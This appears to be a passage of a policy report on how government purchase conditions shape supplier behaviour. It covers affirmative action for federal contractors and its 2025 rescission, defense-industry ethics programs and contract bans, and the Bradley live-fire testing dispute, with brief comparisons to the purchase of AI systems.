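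Most of the paperwork fell on firms with at least 50 employees and a contract of at least $50,000, according to the Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026). The department set that threshold in 1968 and never raised it for inflation. Each year, these firms had to write a plan for every workplace, including those that did no government work. The department estimated that covered firms employed about a quarter of American workers.

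Suppose six of a factory's 100 machinists were from minority groups, in an area where 12 percent of qualified machinists were from such groups. The factory's plan had to set a goal of at least 12 percent and list practical steps toward it. Missing the goal did not break the rules if the firm had made a good-faith effort, and goals did not justify quotas under the regulations.

An office in the Labor Department reviewed about 1 percent of covered workplaces a year. In 2004, a busy year, it carried out 6,529 reviews, according to Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017). Reviewers read the plan and the personnel data, and sometimes visited the workplace. When they found a violation, they usually negotiated a settlement. In 2004 these settlements brought in $34.5 million for more than 9,000 workers. If negotiations failed, the government could cancel the firm's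 contracts or debar it from new ones.

### A threat the government rarely carried out

By 2001 the government had debarred only 43 companies under the order. More than 500,000 companies had held federal contracts since 1972, so fewer than one in 11,000 was debarred. The government later reinstated about 60 percent of the debarred firms, half of them within about nine and a half months.

A firm that earned $1 million from federal contracts and judged its risk by the average would have estimated *G*, its expected loss of government business, at less than $90, which would barely cover an afternoon's work on the plan.

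But the average is misleading, because nearly all firms cooperated. About half of the debarred companies had refused to write a plan or hand over personnel data, so a firm that openly refused must have faced a much higher risk than one that filed its paperwork and made slow progress. The threat of debarment was probably enough to get plans written, but debarment statistics can't show whether those plans changed anyone's hiring.

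### Comparing contractors with other employers

*The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment* (Leonard, 1984) compared more than 68,000 workplaces between 1974 and 1980. Employment of minorities and women grew faster at workplaces subject to the order than at those without contracts. The annual growth rate was 0.84 percent higher for Black men and 2.13 percent higher for Black women. The paper also found that reviews worked, although the government did not target them well.

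This comparison accounts for contractors having started with different workforces, but not for the possibility that their workforces were already changing faster for some other reason.

*The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (Kurtulus 2015) followed more than 100,000 firms from 1973 to 2003 and compared each firm's workforce in years with and without a federal contract. Holding a contract raised the share of Black women by 0.041 percentage points and of Black men by 0.040. The shares of Native American women and men also rose slightly. There was no clear effect for Hispanic or Asian workers, and the share of white women fell by 0.122 points.

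Contractors gained most of their lead in the 1970s and early 1980s. In 1973 the share of Black women was 0.05 points higher at contractors than elsewhere, and by 1983 it was 0.24 points higher. The lead then shrank. The Reagan administration had tried and failed to rescind the order, and had cut the enforcement office's budget instead. The timing suggests that enforcement mattered, though much else changed in the labor market in those years.

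### Workplaces that gained and then lost contracts

Conrad Miller, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, studied 36,030 workplaces that became contractors after 1978, later stopped, and had not become contractors again by 2004. Large employers must report the race and sex of their workers to the government every year. Miller used these reports to track each workplace's share of Black employees before and after its first contract and around the end of its last one. He compared the changes with those at workplaces in the same region that never had a contract.

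Before the first contract, the Black share of employees followed a similar trend in both groups. In the five years after that contract, the share at contractors rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. It rose by about another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract, when the order no longer applied.

The average workplace in this group had 170 employees, so 0.8 points is between one and two people. Still, Miller calculated that a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole American workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white people.

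Miller's estimate is about ten times as large as Kurtulus's, and much of the difference arises because the effect persists after a contract ends. A workplace's Black share might stay at 10 percent for five years, rise steadily to 10.8 percent during five years as a contractor, and reach 11.6 percent five years later. Its average would be 10.4 percent in the contract years and 10.6 percent in the other ten. A simple comparison would suggest that the contract lowered the share, because it counts the years after the contract as years without one.

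### Why the share kept rising

Miller's main explanation is that contractors learned to hire better. An employer that recruits through its current staff will mostly hear about people like them. To meet its goals, a contractor might train personnel specialists, introduce job tests, or build links with schools and employment agencies. Once it has paid for these, it has little reason to give them up, and it may find good candidates it would once have overlooked. The employer survey *What Does Affirmative Action Do?* supports part of this explanation, finding that affirmative action increased the number of recruitment and screening practices firms used.

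Miller could not rule out other explanations for the same pattern. Managers may become less prejudiced after working with Black employees, or those employees may recommend the firm to people they know.

Miller's data give little support to the idea that the Black share of firms' workers kept rising because firms hoped for another contract. After four years without a contract, a workplace had only about an 8 percent chance of getting one in the next year, yet its Black share was still rising. The share also rose about as much at workplaces that later won a new contract as at those that did not.

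Police departments are a partial comparison. Miller and Segal (2012), in *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, studied hiring plans imposed on them after discrimination lawsuits. Black employment rose by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends, and the gains had not eroded 15 years after the plans ended. But the gains stopped growing, which suggests that organizations more often keep a norm than continue to strengthen it.

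### Which firms become contractors

Firms choose whether to seek federal work, and those that already expected to hire more Black workers might be more likely to bid because they would find the order easier to obey. If so, the effects estimated in the studies would include hiring that would have happened without the order. Miller's evidence against this is fairly good. Before their first contract, future contractors had almost the same share of Black workers as other workplaces, and that share was not rising faster.

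Winning a contract may also make a firm grow, and a growing firm hires more people of every kind. Miller found that workplaces did grow as contractors, but the Black share of their employees kept rising even after they lost their contracts and shrank, so growth alone can't explain the increase.

Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022), in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, avoided the problem by comparing contractors just above and below the $50,000 threshold. All of these firms had won federal work, but only those above the threshold had to write affirmative action plans. Using data from 2000 to 2014 for 18 states and the District of Columbia, they found no effect of the plans on any minority group's share of jobs or new hires. They also detected no effect from becoming a contractor. The paper was a draft they were still revising.

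Most of Miller's data come from earlier years, so both results could be right. Amano-Patiño and colleagues blame weak enforcement, noting that the office's staff fell by 28 percent between 2001 and 2010. But they also found that workplaces did not change after a review. If that is correct, more reviews of the same kind would not have helped, and the office needed tougher ones.

None of these studies shows how many of the Black workers that contractors hired would otherwise have had no job. Contractors may have hired some of them away from other employers.

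### From hiring rules to AI safeguards

About half of the workplaces Miller studied were in retail, where most customers are members of the public, so the government was not a dominant buyer for many of these firms. Its conditions still changed their hiring. The firms could comply cheaply, and the Civil Rights Act already held their competitors to the basic rule against discrimination. A purchase condition that requires something equally cheap, such as an incident log, might work on an AI company with large sales outside government. A condition that made it lose important customers probably would not.

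The persistence may also carry over to AI suppliers, but more for some safeguards than others. A company that hires a testing team for a government contract could well keep the team afterward, but it can switch off a filter in minutes.

Johnson's order also covered every workplace a contractor owned, whereas AI purchase conditions usually cover only the version that the government buys.

AI safeguards are also harder to measure. Officials could count a firm's employees and compare the result with the local labor market, but there is no comparable standard count of an AI supplier's safeguards. A slow average improvement like the one Miller measured would also offer little reassurance if one missing safeguard led to a disaster.

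### The reversal of January 2025

On January 21, 2025, President Trump revoked Johnson's order, and three days later the Department of Labor told its staff to stop enforcing it. Both presidents acted under their authority over federal contracting, without a vote in Congress. A later president could revoke the July 2025 order on AI purchases just as easily.

National Nurses United, a union, argued that Congress had given the affirmative action rules legal standing of their own by mentioning them in a civil rights statute. The Department of Labor rejected this argument and, after receiving 917 public comments, rescinded the regulations in a final rule that took effect on October 26, 2026.

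The department argued that the old rules were unlawful as well as unnecessary. It said a gap between a workforce and the local population does not prove discrimination, because people choose different occupations. Yet firms had to set numerical goals by race and sex and risked an investigation if they made too little progress. The department said this pushed employers to treat individuals differently by race, regardless of the regulations' wording on quotas. It quoted Laurence Silberman, who had helped design the system and wrote in 1977 that numerical standards had "led ineluctably to the very quotas" he had wanted to avoid.

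The National Women's Law Center and its allies replied that firms only had to find gaps and understand the barriers behind them. Evidence from the 1970s partly supports each side. Leonard found that contractors rarely met their goals, so the goals were not rigid quotas, but firms with higher goals made larger gains. The goals therefore seem to have influenced hiring, and the legal dispute is about whether the government may influence hiring in this way.

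Trump's January order also added a term to federal contracts requiring contractors to certify that they run no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs that violate federal antidiscrimination law. Contractors must also agree that obeying this law is material to the government's decision to pay them. This exposes them to penalties under the False Claims Act, which prohibits knowingly making false statements to get government money.

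A second order, in March 2026, required contracts to include a clause against "racially discriminatory DEI activities", defined as treating people differently by race or ethnicity in areas such as recruitment and employment. Mondaq reported that officials were to try to add the clause to existing contracts by July 24 and consider terminating the contracts of firms that refused.

| | Johnson's order, as amended | Trump's orders of 2025 and 2026 |
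|---|---|---|
| What contractors promise | No discrimination, and active efforts to recruit minorities and women | No DEI programs that break antidiscrimination law, and no different treatment by race or ethnicity |
| What they must provide | A yearly plan for each workplace, and personnel data on request | A certification, and records on request |
| What they risk | Back pay, canceled contracts, debarment | Canceled contracts, debarment, False Claims Act penalties |

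Both sets of terms forbid racial discrimination, and Congress did not change the law on discrimination between them, but officials began looking for different conduct. In 2024, a contractor that recruited at historically Black colleges could list the visits in its plan as a step toward its goals, but in 2026 it might wonder whether an official would call them discriminatory.

### The lawsuits

Baltimore and two academic associations challenged the 2025 orders, and a district court blocked the certification. The Fourth Circuit lifted the block on February 6, 2026, in *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump*. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the court reasoned that the certification covers only programs that already break the law. But the court did not say which programs those are, and it left employers free to challenge particular enforcement actions.

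A contractor has to certify that its programs are legal without knowing how the administration will read the law, and a mistake could be expensive. A cautious contractor may therefore drop lawful programs.

In June, nineteen state attorneys general and the District of Columbia sued over the March 2026 order (National Law Review's *Federal Contractors Face Uncertainty*, 2026). The government asked the court to dismiss the case (Law360's *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO*). On October 14, a federal judge in Maryland denied other challengers' request to block the order (Wiessner, 2026, *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). The judge found that these challengers had not shown a likely violation of free speech (Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*).

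### Whether contractors changed their practices

Indirect evidence is mixed. In April 2025 a group of former Labor Department officials published an *Open Letter to Contractors from Former DOL Officials*, which urged firms to weigh the risks of "backing away" from equal opportunity practices. The officials probably thought firms were tempted to do so. The Fourth Circuit's opinion describes a canceled conference and a halted research project, but these involved grants and universities rather than ordinary contractors.

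According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the March 2026 order reflected the administration's belief that some contractors were continuing discriminatory DEI activities, sometimes out of public view. This is weak evidence that the activities continued, because the administration needed a reason for a second order, but it fits Miller's finding that hiring practices can outlast the rule that prompted them.

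The workplaces Miller studied, however, faced much less pressure to drop affirmative action. When their contracts ended, the government stopped requiring it but did not punish firms that continued it. Since 2025, contractors have had to consider that keeping a program could lose them their federal business. Norms that last after a buyer stops requiring them may therefore not last if the buyer opposes them.

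## Ethics programs and contract bans for defense suppliers since 1986

The Pentagon has banned many suppliers for dishonesty, whereas the Labor Department rarely banned a contractor over its hiring. The Pentagon suspended or debarred firms and individuals 652 times in 1985, up from 78 in 1980. Since 1986 it has also encouraged suppliers to police themselves, partly by treating firms with ethics programs more leniently when something goes wrong.

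### The scandals of the 1980s

By May 1985, investigators had 131 cases open against 45 of the Pentagon's 100 largest contractors. They suspected firms of inflating prices, charging workers' hours to the wrong contract, substituting materials and paying kickbacks. General Dynamics, the largest contractor, had billed the Pentagon for one executive's dog-kennel fees and another's country-club dues, according to the Corporate Research Project's *General Dynamics*. The Pentagon suspended the company twice that year.

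General Electric pleaded guilty to a 108-count indictment and faced a fine of about $1 million. Representative John Dingell pointed out in the Los Angeles Times (1985) that the company's annual business with the government was 4,000 times that amount. But he agreed that the government was in no position to punish such large suppliers severely.

President Ronald Reagan asked a commission led by David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, to recommend reforms. The Packard Commission's *Conduct and Accountability*, published in June 1986, argued that more auditors and prosecutors could not solve the problem. The Justice Department was already declining about six in ten of the fraud cases that agencies sent it. Pentagon overseers also needlessly duplicated one another's work in 14 of 25 reviews they carried out at two contractors' sites in 1984.

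The commission wanted contractors to prevent and report misconduct themselves. In a survey for the commission, 92 percent of the 61 defense firms that replied already had a written code of conduct. But only 27 percent had standards on billing, 46 percent on accurate timecards and 21 percent on protecting whistleblowers. About half of the firms with codes gave a copy to every employee. A code without timecard standards is little help to an engineer whose manager tells her to charge her hours to the wrong contract.

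### The Defense Industry Initiative

Eighteen large contractors responded to the commission's interim findings by drafting a set of principles, according to the Defense Industry Initiative's *About DII*. The first chair was Jack Welch, the head of General Electric, which had pleaded guilty the year before. General Dynamics' *Commitment to Ethics* says that company was also a founding member. By July 1986, 32 firms had promised to:

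- adopt a written code of business ethics;
- train employees to follow it;
- let employees report violations without fear of retaliation;
- monitor their own compliance and voluntarily report violations of procurement law to the government;
- share their methods with other firms at an annual forum;
- account for their progress in public.

Under the last promise, each company's outside accountants or a similar independent organization would complete a yearly questionnaire. An independent body would then publish only industry-wide results, so readers could not tell which firms were doing badly. The 18 questions covered whether a company had measures such as a code, a training program and a confidential way to report misconduct. None covered how many violations the company had found or whether the number was falling.

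No law yet required any of this, but the signatories had reason to expect one. The commission had warned that contractors who did nothing risked government action "that may be both excessive and unavailing". Suspensions were also rising fast. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Under the Gun*, a General Dynamics executive said he understood that other firms had studied what happened to his company and taken similar corrective steps.

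One firm's scandal could hurt the others. In a poll for the commission, Americans on average thought that almost half of the defense budget was lost to waste and fraud. The commission considered this estimate far too high but feared that such mistrust would weaken support for military spending, on which all the signatories depended. In the supplier's inequality, *G* was most of a specialized defense firm's revenue, and codes and training cost little by comparison.

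Most of the Pentagon's roughly 60,000 prime contractors did not join the initiative. GAO supported it but was disappointed in 1988 by how few contractors had adopted its principles. The initiative had 45 members in January 2003, according to the trade association NDIA's *Self-governance remains imperative*, though by then mergers had left fewer large firms to recruit.

### How a contract ban works

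An ethics program helps a firm most when the government is deciding whether to ban the firm. An agency's suspending and debarring official makes that decision. In the Army, Navy and Air Force, this official works in the general counsel's office. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* allows a ban only to protect the government, "not for purposes of punishment", so the official must decide whether the firm is "presently responsible", meaning fit to receive contracts now. A firm that committed fraud three years ago may meet that standard if it has removed the people involved and repaired its controls.

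| | Suspension | Debarment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stops new contracts during an investigation or court case | Stops new contracts for a set period |
| Evidence | "Adequate evidence"; an indictment is enough | A conviction or civil judgment, or proof that misconduct is more likely than not |
| Notice and reply | The firm can object after the suspension begins | The firm has 30 days to object, but new contracts stop once the official proposes the ban |
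| Usual length | Until the investigation or case ends | No more than three years |

A ban covers the whole company unless officials narrow it. Agencies can usually let existing contracts continue. Other contractors need a compelling reason to give the banned firm a subcontract above $45,000, unless it is for off-the-shelf products. An agency head can also make an exception to the ban by stating compelling reasons in writing.

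The low standard for suspension can hurt a firm that is never convicted. General Dynamics was suspended a second time after an indictment, but the case was later dismissed. The Packard Commission criticized such "automatic" suspensions because the alleged conduct was often years old and the firm might have reformed since. It added that a company heavily engaged in defense work might survive large fines but not a long suspension. It described an alternative, a warning letter that gave a firm the chance to fix problems first. Today's rules allow such letters but do not require them.

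Before debarring a firm, an official should consider up to 17 factors. Several favor firms that did what the commission recommended. The official asks whether the company had effective standards of conduct before the government began investigating, and whether it reported the problem promptly, cooperated, repaid the money, disciplined those responsible and introduced new ethics training. None of this guarantees leniency, and an official considering a suspension may ignore these factors.

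### From voluntary to mandatory disclosure

A firm that reported its own misconduct could hope for a lighter penalty but was sure to be investigated, while the government might never find out about a firm that said nothing. In May 2007 the Justice Department asked for tougher rules, and in June 2008 Congress passed the Close the Contractor Fraud Loophole Act. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2007-006, Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program* (2008) sets out the resulting rule, which took effect that December.

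Contractors must now tell the agency's inspector general when they have credible evidence of bribery, fraud, conflicts of interest or false claims connected with a federal contract. A contractor can be banned if a senior manager knowingly fails to disclose such evidence or a significant overpayment. The duty to disclose lasts until three years after the final payment. Some firms objected that Congress had not asked for this penalty. The agencies replied that they had begun writing the rule as a matter of policy before the law passed and did not need a statute to justify every part of it.

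Suppose a manager discovers that her firm has overcharged the Pentagon by $2 million. Reporting it would cost $5 million in repayments and legal fees and carry a 2 percent chance of a contract ban that would cost $50 million, for an expected cost of $6 million. If she says nothing, the government has a 15 percent chance of finding out, in which case the firm would pay $10 million and face a 50 percent chance of the same ban. The expected cost of saying nothing is therefore $5.25 million, which is less than the expected cost of reporting.

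If concealment is itself a reason for a ban and raises the chance of one from 50 to 90 percent, the expected cost of silence becomes $8.25 million, and reporting is cheaper. But the threat of a ban encourages reporting only if discovery is likely enough. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected cost of silence would be $5.5 million, and silence would again be cheaper.

Small businesses and firms selling commercial products must disclose misconduct, but they do not have to run the full system of internal controls. An AI company that sells to agencies on commercial terms is therefore exempt from much of the program required of a missile maker, and the regulation does not apply at all to one with an "other transaction" agreement.

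### Boeing's suspension, 2003 to 2005

In 1998 Boeing and Lockheed Martin competed for contracts to launch military satellites on a new generation of rockets. The Air Force later discovered that Boeing had held thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents during the competition. In July 2003 it suspended three Boeing business units and three former employees (U.S. Air Force, *AF announces Boeing inquiry results*). The suspension would still apply to the units after any reorganization, so Boeing could not escape it by moving the work elsewhere in the company.

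The Air Force also cut Boeing's launches under the 1998 contract from 19 to 12 and gave the other seven to Lockheed. It disqualified Boeing from three more launches, which it also planned to give Lockheed. Peter Teets, the under secretary of the Air Force, said he hoped "all contractors will take note" (Spaceflight Now's *U.S. Air Force announces inquiry results*). Despite the regulation's language about protection, deterring other firms is hard to separate from punishing Boeing.

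Within three months the Air Force had made two exceptions. In August it extended a contract for Boeing's older Delta II rocket, which launched satellites for the Global Positioning System, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003). In September it hired Boeing to launch a spy satellite from California because only Boeing could then do the job, according to an announcement reproduced in U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific's *AIR FORCE AWARDS FINAL EELV BUY II* (2003).

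The suspension also weakened the Air Force's position as a buyer. In December the Air Force gave Lockheed another spy satellite launch without competition because Boeing could not bid (U.S. Air Force's *Officials announce EELV contract award* (2003)).

Officials had expected to lift the suspension after 60 to 90 days if Boeing trained its staff, set up a hotline and reformed the units involved. It lasted 20 months, longer than any previous suspension of a major American defense contractor, according to FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*. Teets estimated that Boeing had lost about $1.2 billion in revenue, and the company reimbursed the Air Force $1.9 million for the inquiry. When Teets lifted the suspension in March 2005, he cited the country's need for two launch systems, and the Air Force pointed to changes in Boeing's processes and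 culture (U.S. Air Force's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*).

A buyer can impose a heavy penalty on a supplier it needs if another supplier can do part of the work. The Air Force moved launches from Boeing to Lockheed where Lockheed could fly them, and made an exception where it could not. The size of the penalty depended at least as much on what Lockheed could do as on how serious Boeing's conduct was. The Air Force also reduced its future dependence on Boeing by letting Lockheed develop its own launch site in California, a $220 million project that the Air Force said it would help with.

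### Did the ethics programs change conduct?

In September 1986, three months after the contractors published their principles, federal investigators began Operation Ill Wind. They found that Pentagon officials, consultants and defense firms were trading in bribes and inside information. Melvyn Paisley, a senior Navy official, had rigged bidding on hundreds of millions of dollars of weapons to favor firms that secretly paid him. By January 1993 the investigation had led to the convictions of nine officials, 42 consultants and executives, and seven companies, according to CNN Money (1993). Unisys, the 15th-largest defense contractor, agreed to pay $163 million.

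Ill Wind is weak evidence that the new programs failed, since some of the corruption began before the programs could have had much effect. But it does show that a scandal and a public promise in 1986 had not rid the industry of corruption.

Later counts of misconduct are also hard to interpret. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, examined 43 large contractors in *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002). Since 1990 they had incurred about $3.4 billion in penalties, settlements and cleanup costs, and courts had convicted 16 of them of a total of 28 crimes. The total includes pollution cases, which have little to do with honesty toward the Pentagon. A good ethics program can also make a firm's record look worse, because each problem the firm reports may become another case. POGO's *Survey of Defense Contractor Signatories* lists several fraud settlements that began with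 a voluntary disclosure.

The most systematic survey is GAO's *Defense Contracting Integrity* (2009). In September 2008, just before disclosure became mandatory, GAO questioned all 57 companies that had received more than $500 million in Pentagon contracts in 2006.

| Practice | Companies reporting it, out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Written code of conduct | 55 |
| Hotline or other internal way to report misconduct | 55 |
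| Required ethics training for staff on Pentagon contracts | 51 |
| Formal policy of voluntarily disclosing violations to the Pentagon | 34 |
| Quarterly oversight of ethics managers by top management | 25 |

Nearly every firm had adopted the practices that were inexpensive and carried little risk. Far fewer had a formal policy on the practice that could expose them to an investigation, even though the initiative's founders had promised it 22 years earlier. The companies reported this themselves, and GAO did not test whether their programs worked. After fraud cases in Iraq, Kuwait and Afghanistan, the officials who wrote the federal rules had already concluded that voluntary standards were no longer strong enough.

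A company's ethics program can reduce what the government learns. Government Executive (2009) reported that firms with their own hotlines did not have to display posters for the Pentagon's hotline, which received nearly 14,000 calls in fiscal 2008 and produced 2,000 referrals for investigation. Employees who called their company instead did not get the same legal protection as whistleblowers.

Neither survey compared changes in misconduct at firms that adopted ethics programs with changes at similar firms that had none, as Miller did for hiring. By 2008, such a comparison was nearly impossible among the largest contractors, because only two of the 57 reported having no program. The threat of bans and legislation clearly helped spread ethics offices, codes and training, but whether these reduced fraud, and by how much, is unknown.

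### Refusing a customer on moral grounds

All of these programs are about honesty toward the buyer. The first principle in the Defense Industry Initiative's current *DII Principles* commits members to act honestly with the government, protect taxpayers' resources and provide good products for the armed forces. The officials who wrote the 2008 rule said that it "does not prescribe specific ethical requirements" and that firms were free to set higher standards. But the rules on bans don't protect a firm that acts on those higher standards when its customer objects.

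There appears to be no documented case in which an ethics program protected a supplier that refused a lawful government request on moral grounds. The initiative's promise against retaliation covers how companies treat their employees, so it doesn't protect a company from retaliation by the government. The promise would also have done little for the Thiokol engineers, because they were arguing about an engineering risk rather than reporting a violation.

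The timing of a refusal matters a great deal under the debarment rules. Declining to bid, or rejecting a proposed contract term, is not among the listed causes for a ban. Willful failure to perform a signed contract is, and the rules make no exception for conscience. An AI company that accepted an "any lawful use" term and later blocked a lawful military task could therefore face debarment, while one that rejected the term at the start would have broken no promise. (An official might still try the catch-all cause, which covers anything serious enough to affect a firm's present responsibility.)

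Anthropic rejected the term at the start, and the Pentagon excluded it through supply chain risk designations instead of debarment. The Pentagon can therefore exclude a firm that has never deceived it, without having to show fraud or breach of contract.

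## Independent weapons testing required by Congress

Ethics programs and contract bans apply to the Pentagon's suppliers, but Congress has also placed a check on the Pentagon as a buyer. Since 1983 an independent director has overseen tests of major weapons in realistic conditions and reported the results to Congress. After a dispute over the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, an Army troop carrier, Congress also passed a law in 1986 that requires tests with live munitions before a weapon goes into full production.

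### Why a buyer may want an easy test

Unlike most buyers, a military service may not want to learn about a weapon's faults before paying for it, because it has spent years developing the weapon and defending it in budget hearings. The Pentagon rewards program managers for getting a system into production, and a bad test can delay or shrink the order. The supplier wants the order too. The soldiers who will use the weapon don't manage the program, though they have the most to gain from a hard test.

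GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) concluded that realistic tests threatened "business as usual" in procurement, though it did not question the integrity of anyone involved. The services' response to a 1983 proposal fits that conclusion. The defense secretary's office had suggested a joint program to fire Soviet munitions at American equipment loaded for combat. The Marine Corps recommended against it, and the Army, the Navy and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted further study. Only the Air Force agreed to support it, with conditions. Objections included high costs, duplicated work and the Joint Chiefs' view that computer simulation had generally been successful. All the services eventually took part, but the program left out ships.

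### What Burton and the Army each wanted

James Burton, an Air Force colonel in the defense secretary's office, managed the joint program. He wanted "full-up" tests, in which the target is a complete vehicle carrying its normal fuel, hydraulic fluid and ammunition. He thought their main purpose was to find out what killed and injured crews and how to prevent it. To avoid bias, he also wanted to select shots using records of where weapons had hit vehicles in past wars.

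The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory mainly wanted data to check its computer models. For that purpose, a full-up test can be wasteful. If the vehicle explodes, the testers lose an expensive target and may be unable to tell which parts failed first. A vehicle with water in its fuel tanks and dummy ammunition can survive several shots, and testers can see where the debris went.

But the models had a weak basis. Much of their data came from 68 explosions against non-working tanks in Canada in the late 1950s. Analysts had reduced those results to a curve that predicted damage from the size of the hole in the armor, with no separate allowance for blast or pressure. GAO thought critics had somewhat overstated the models' inaccuracy, but it found that only full-up tests showed the damage directly under realistic conditions. Such tests had already produced several results that nobody had predicted.

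### Ten shots that avoided the ammunition

In 1985 the Army fired ten shots at combat-loaded Bradley fighting vehicles and aimed all ten to avoid the stored ammunition. Army testers said there was little uncertainty about what would happen if a round hit the ammunition.

Avoiding the ammunition in tests makes sense for calibrating a model but not for estimating casualties. Suppose a vehicle carries nine people, and one hit in five reaches the ammunition and kills them all. The other four hits kill one person each. The average is 2.6 deaths per hit, but tests that avoid the ammunition would suggest an average of one. The Army also tested the cavalry version of the Bradley, which carried five soldiers, but not the infantry version, which carried nine.

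To put the results in context, the Army fired at a comparable foreign vehicle. It could not get the right ammunition to store inside, so it used American munitions, which it said in a draft report might react more violently. In its December 1985 report to Congress, the Army left out this warning and cited the comparison as evidence that the Bradley was less vulnerable. Test officials argued that the substitution could have strongly affected only one of the ten shots.

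GAO's *Concerns About the Army's Vulnerability Testing*, released in early 1986, found that the tests gave no realistic picture of the Bradley's vulnerability or likely casualties. It said the Army had set test conditions that made the vehicle seem less vulnerable.

Burton and several Army generals testified about the tests before a House subcommittee on January 28, 1986, according to *Regarding Bradley Fighting Vehicle* (2023). The Army reasonably pointed out that the test weapons were more powerful than those the Bradley was designed to withstand, so penetration was almost certain. It also argued that units with Bradleys and modern tanks were superior to opposing forces. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *We're Being Shortchanged on New Army Vehicle* objected that no reliable field measurements supported this.

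In GAO's 1987 report, the chance of losing a vehicle is the chance that the enemy engages it, times the chance of a hit if engaged, times the chance that a hit destroys it. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, the result is 0.14. Live-fire tests measure only the last of these probabilities. Tactics that halve the first would cut losses as much as armor that halves the last, so the Army was right that vulnerability is only part of the risk. That is a reason to test the tactics as well, as GAO also recommended, but not a reason to aim test shots away from the ammunition.

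### The dispute over where to aim

The defense secretary's office told the Army to use combat data to choose the next set of shots. The Army took the directions of attack from combat records, but drew an ellipse around the center of the vehicle and let the test director pick any point inside it. The Army said that gunners aim for the center and that 68 percent of shots would land within the ellipse.

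The 68 percent figure was a statistical mistake. In a normal distribution, 68 percent of shots fall within one standard deviation of the average if they vary in only one direction. But shots at a vehicle vary vertically and horizontally, and the share inside a one-standard-deviation ellipse is 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39 percent. In combat the share was lower still, because vehicles move, hills hide parts of them, and gunners are under fire. Only 29 percent of recorded hits by one common rocket-propelled grenade fell inside the ellipse.

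If ten shots were fired, the Army's method would aim all of them near the Bradley's center, but based on combat records, only about three would hit there. This could have made the Bradley look safer, because a redesign had moved less vulnerable components toward the center.

In his 1993 memoir, *The Pentagon Wars*, Burton accused the Army of rigging tests to protect the program. GAO found no evidence that the Army intended to bias this selection, but thought it was probably biased anyway. People who believe in a vehicle can choose favorable tests without meaning to deceive anyone, which is a good reason to have someone else choose the tests.

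A board of the National Research Council worked out a compromise. Testers would choose at random from shots that passed through the crew compartment. If a shot would clearly destroy the vehicle, they could record the loss without firing. Random selection made it harder to avoid the vehicle's weak points, but the rules still left out damage that began outside the crew compartment.

### Later tests and changes to the vehicle

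The second round of tests began in March 1986, but the Army suspended it over a disagreement with the Pentagon, according to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986). Congress then ordered the Pentagon to compare the Army's improved "high survivability" Bradley with a "minimum casualty vehicle" that the defense secretary's office had encouraged. The Pentagon's eventual report covered both the infantry and cavalry versions, as GAO had recommended.

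GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) warned that in these tests the Army would fire too few rounds from some likely enemy weapons to produce statistically significant results, and would rely on computer models to analyze them.

Even so, by December 1987 the Army had decided to rearrange the ammunition inside the vehicle because of the test results, according to GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987). The Army's engineers may have learned little about exploding ammunition that they didn't already know, but the tests documented the danger, so Congress could ask what the Army was doing about it.

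By 1990 the modification program included extra armor, liners to protect the crew from flying debris inside the turret, new fuel and ammunition storage, and changes to the automatic fire extinguishers, according to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990). The tests did not prompt all of these changes, since the Army was already working on a more survivable version when Congress ordered the comparison.

It is harder to show that the changes saved lives, because casualties also depend on how often the enemy hits a vehicle. A good comparison would look at similar hits on modified and unmodified Bradleys, but nobody appears to have published one. The tests also measured injuries crudely. Most live-fire tests used plywood mannequins, which cost about $8 each and could show damage from debris but not from pressure, heat or flash.

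Combat losses support testing vehicles and aircraft with fuel and ammunition aboard. Fire and explosion brought down at least half of the roughly 5,000 American aircraft lost in Vietnam, and a test without them aboard can't reproduce a fire or an explosion.

### What a bad report can stop

The Senate voted 91 to 5 in 1983 to create the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, according to an August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Lawmakers were reacting to rifles that had jammed in Vietnam and to test failures of the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun. Operational tests examine whether a weapon is useful in combat, which it may not be even if it meets its technical specifications.

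The services still run most of the tests. The director's office approves their plans, observes the tests and reports its own conclusions. The director answers directly to both the defense secretary and Congress, so the office has an outside audience that NASA's internal safety office lacked. If the annual report to Congress is classified, the director must also provide an unclassified version.

The live-fire law, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 1987, covers vehicles and aircraft that carry people, along with major munitions and missiles. None may go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until realistic tests are complete. During the tests, vehicles must carry all the flammable and explosive materials they would have in combat. The tests must happen early enough for the service to correct a faulty design, and the program pays for them. The law made the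 defense secretary responsible, and the testing director's office now oversees live-fire tests as well.

The secretary can waive the tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and the president can waive them in wartime. More importantly, the law requires a service to complete the tests but doesn't require the weapon to pass them, so the service can still buy it after a damning report. The Navy's submarine safety office, by contrast, can withhold certification until someone fixes the problem.

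An unfavorable test report affects a weapons program only if someone with power over the budget acts on it. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York in 1985 after it again performed poorly in tests. GAO had called the Bradley highly vulnerable to antitank weapons, but the Army kept it and, under pressure from Congress, modified it.

### The staff cuts of May 2025

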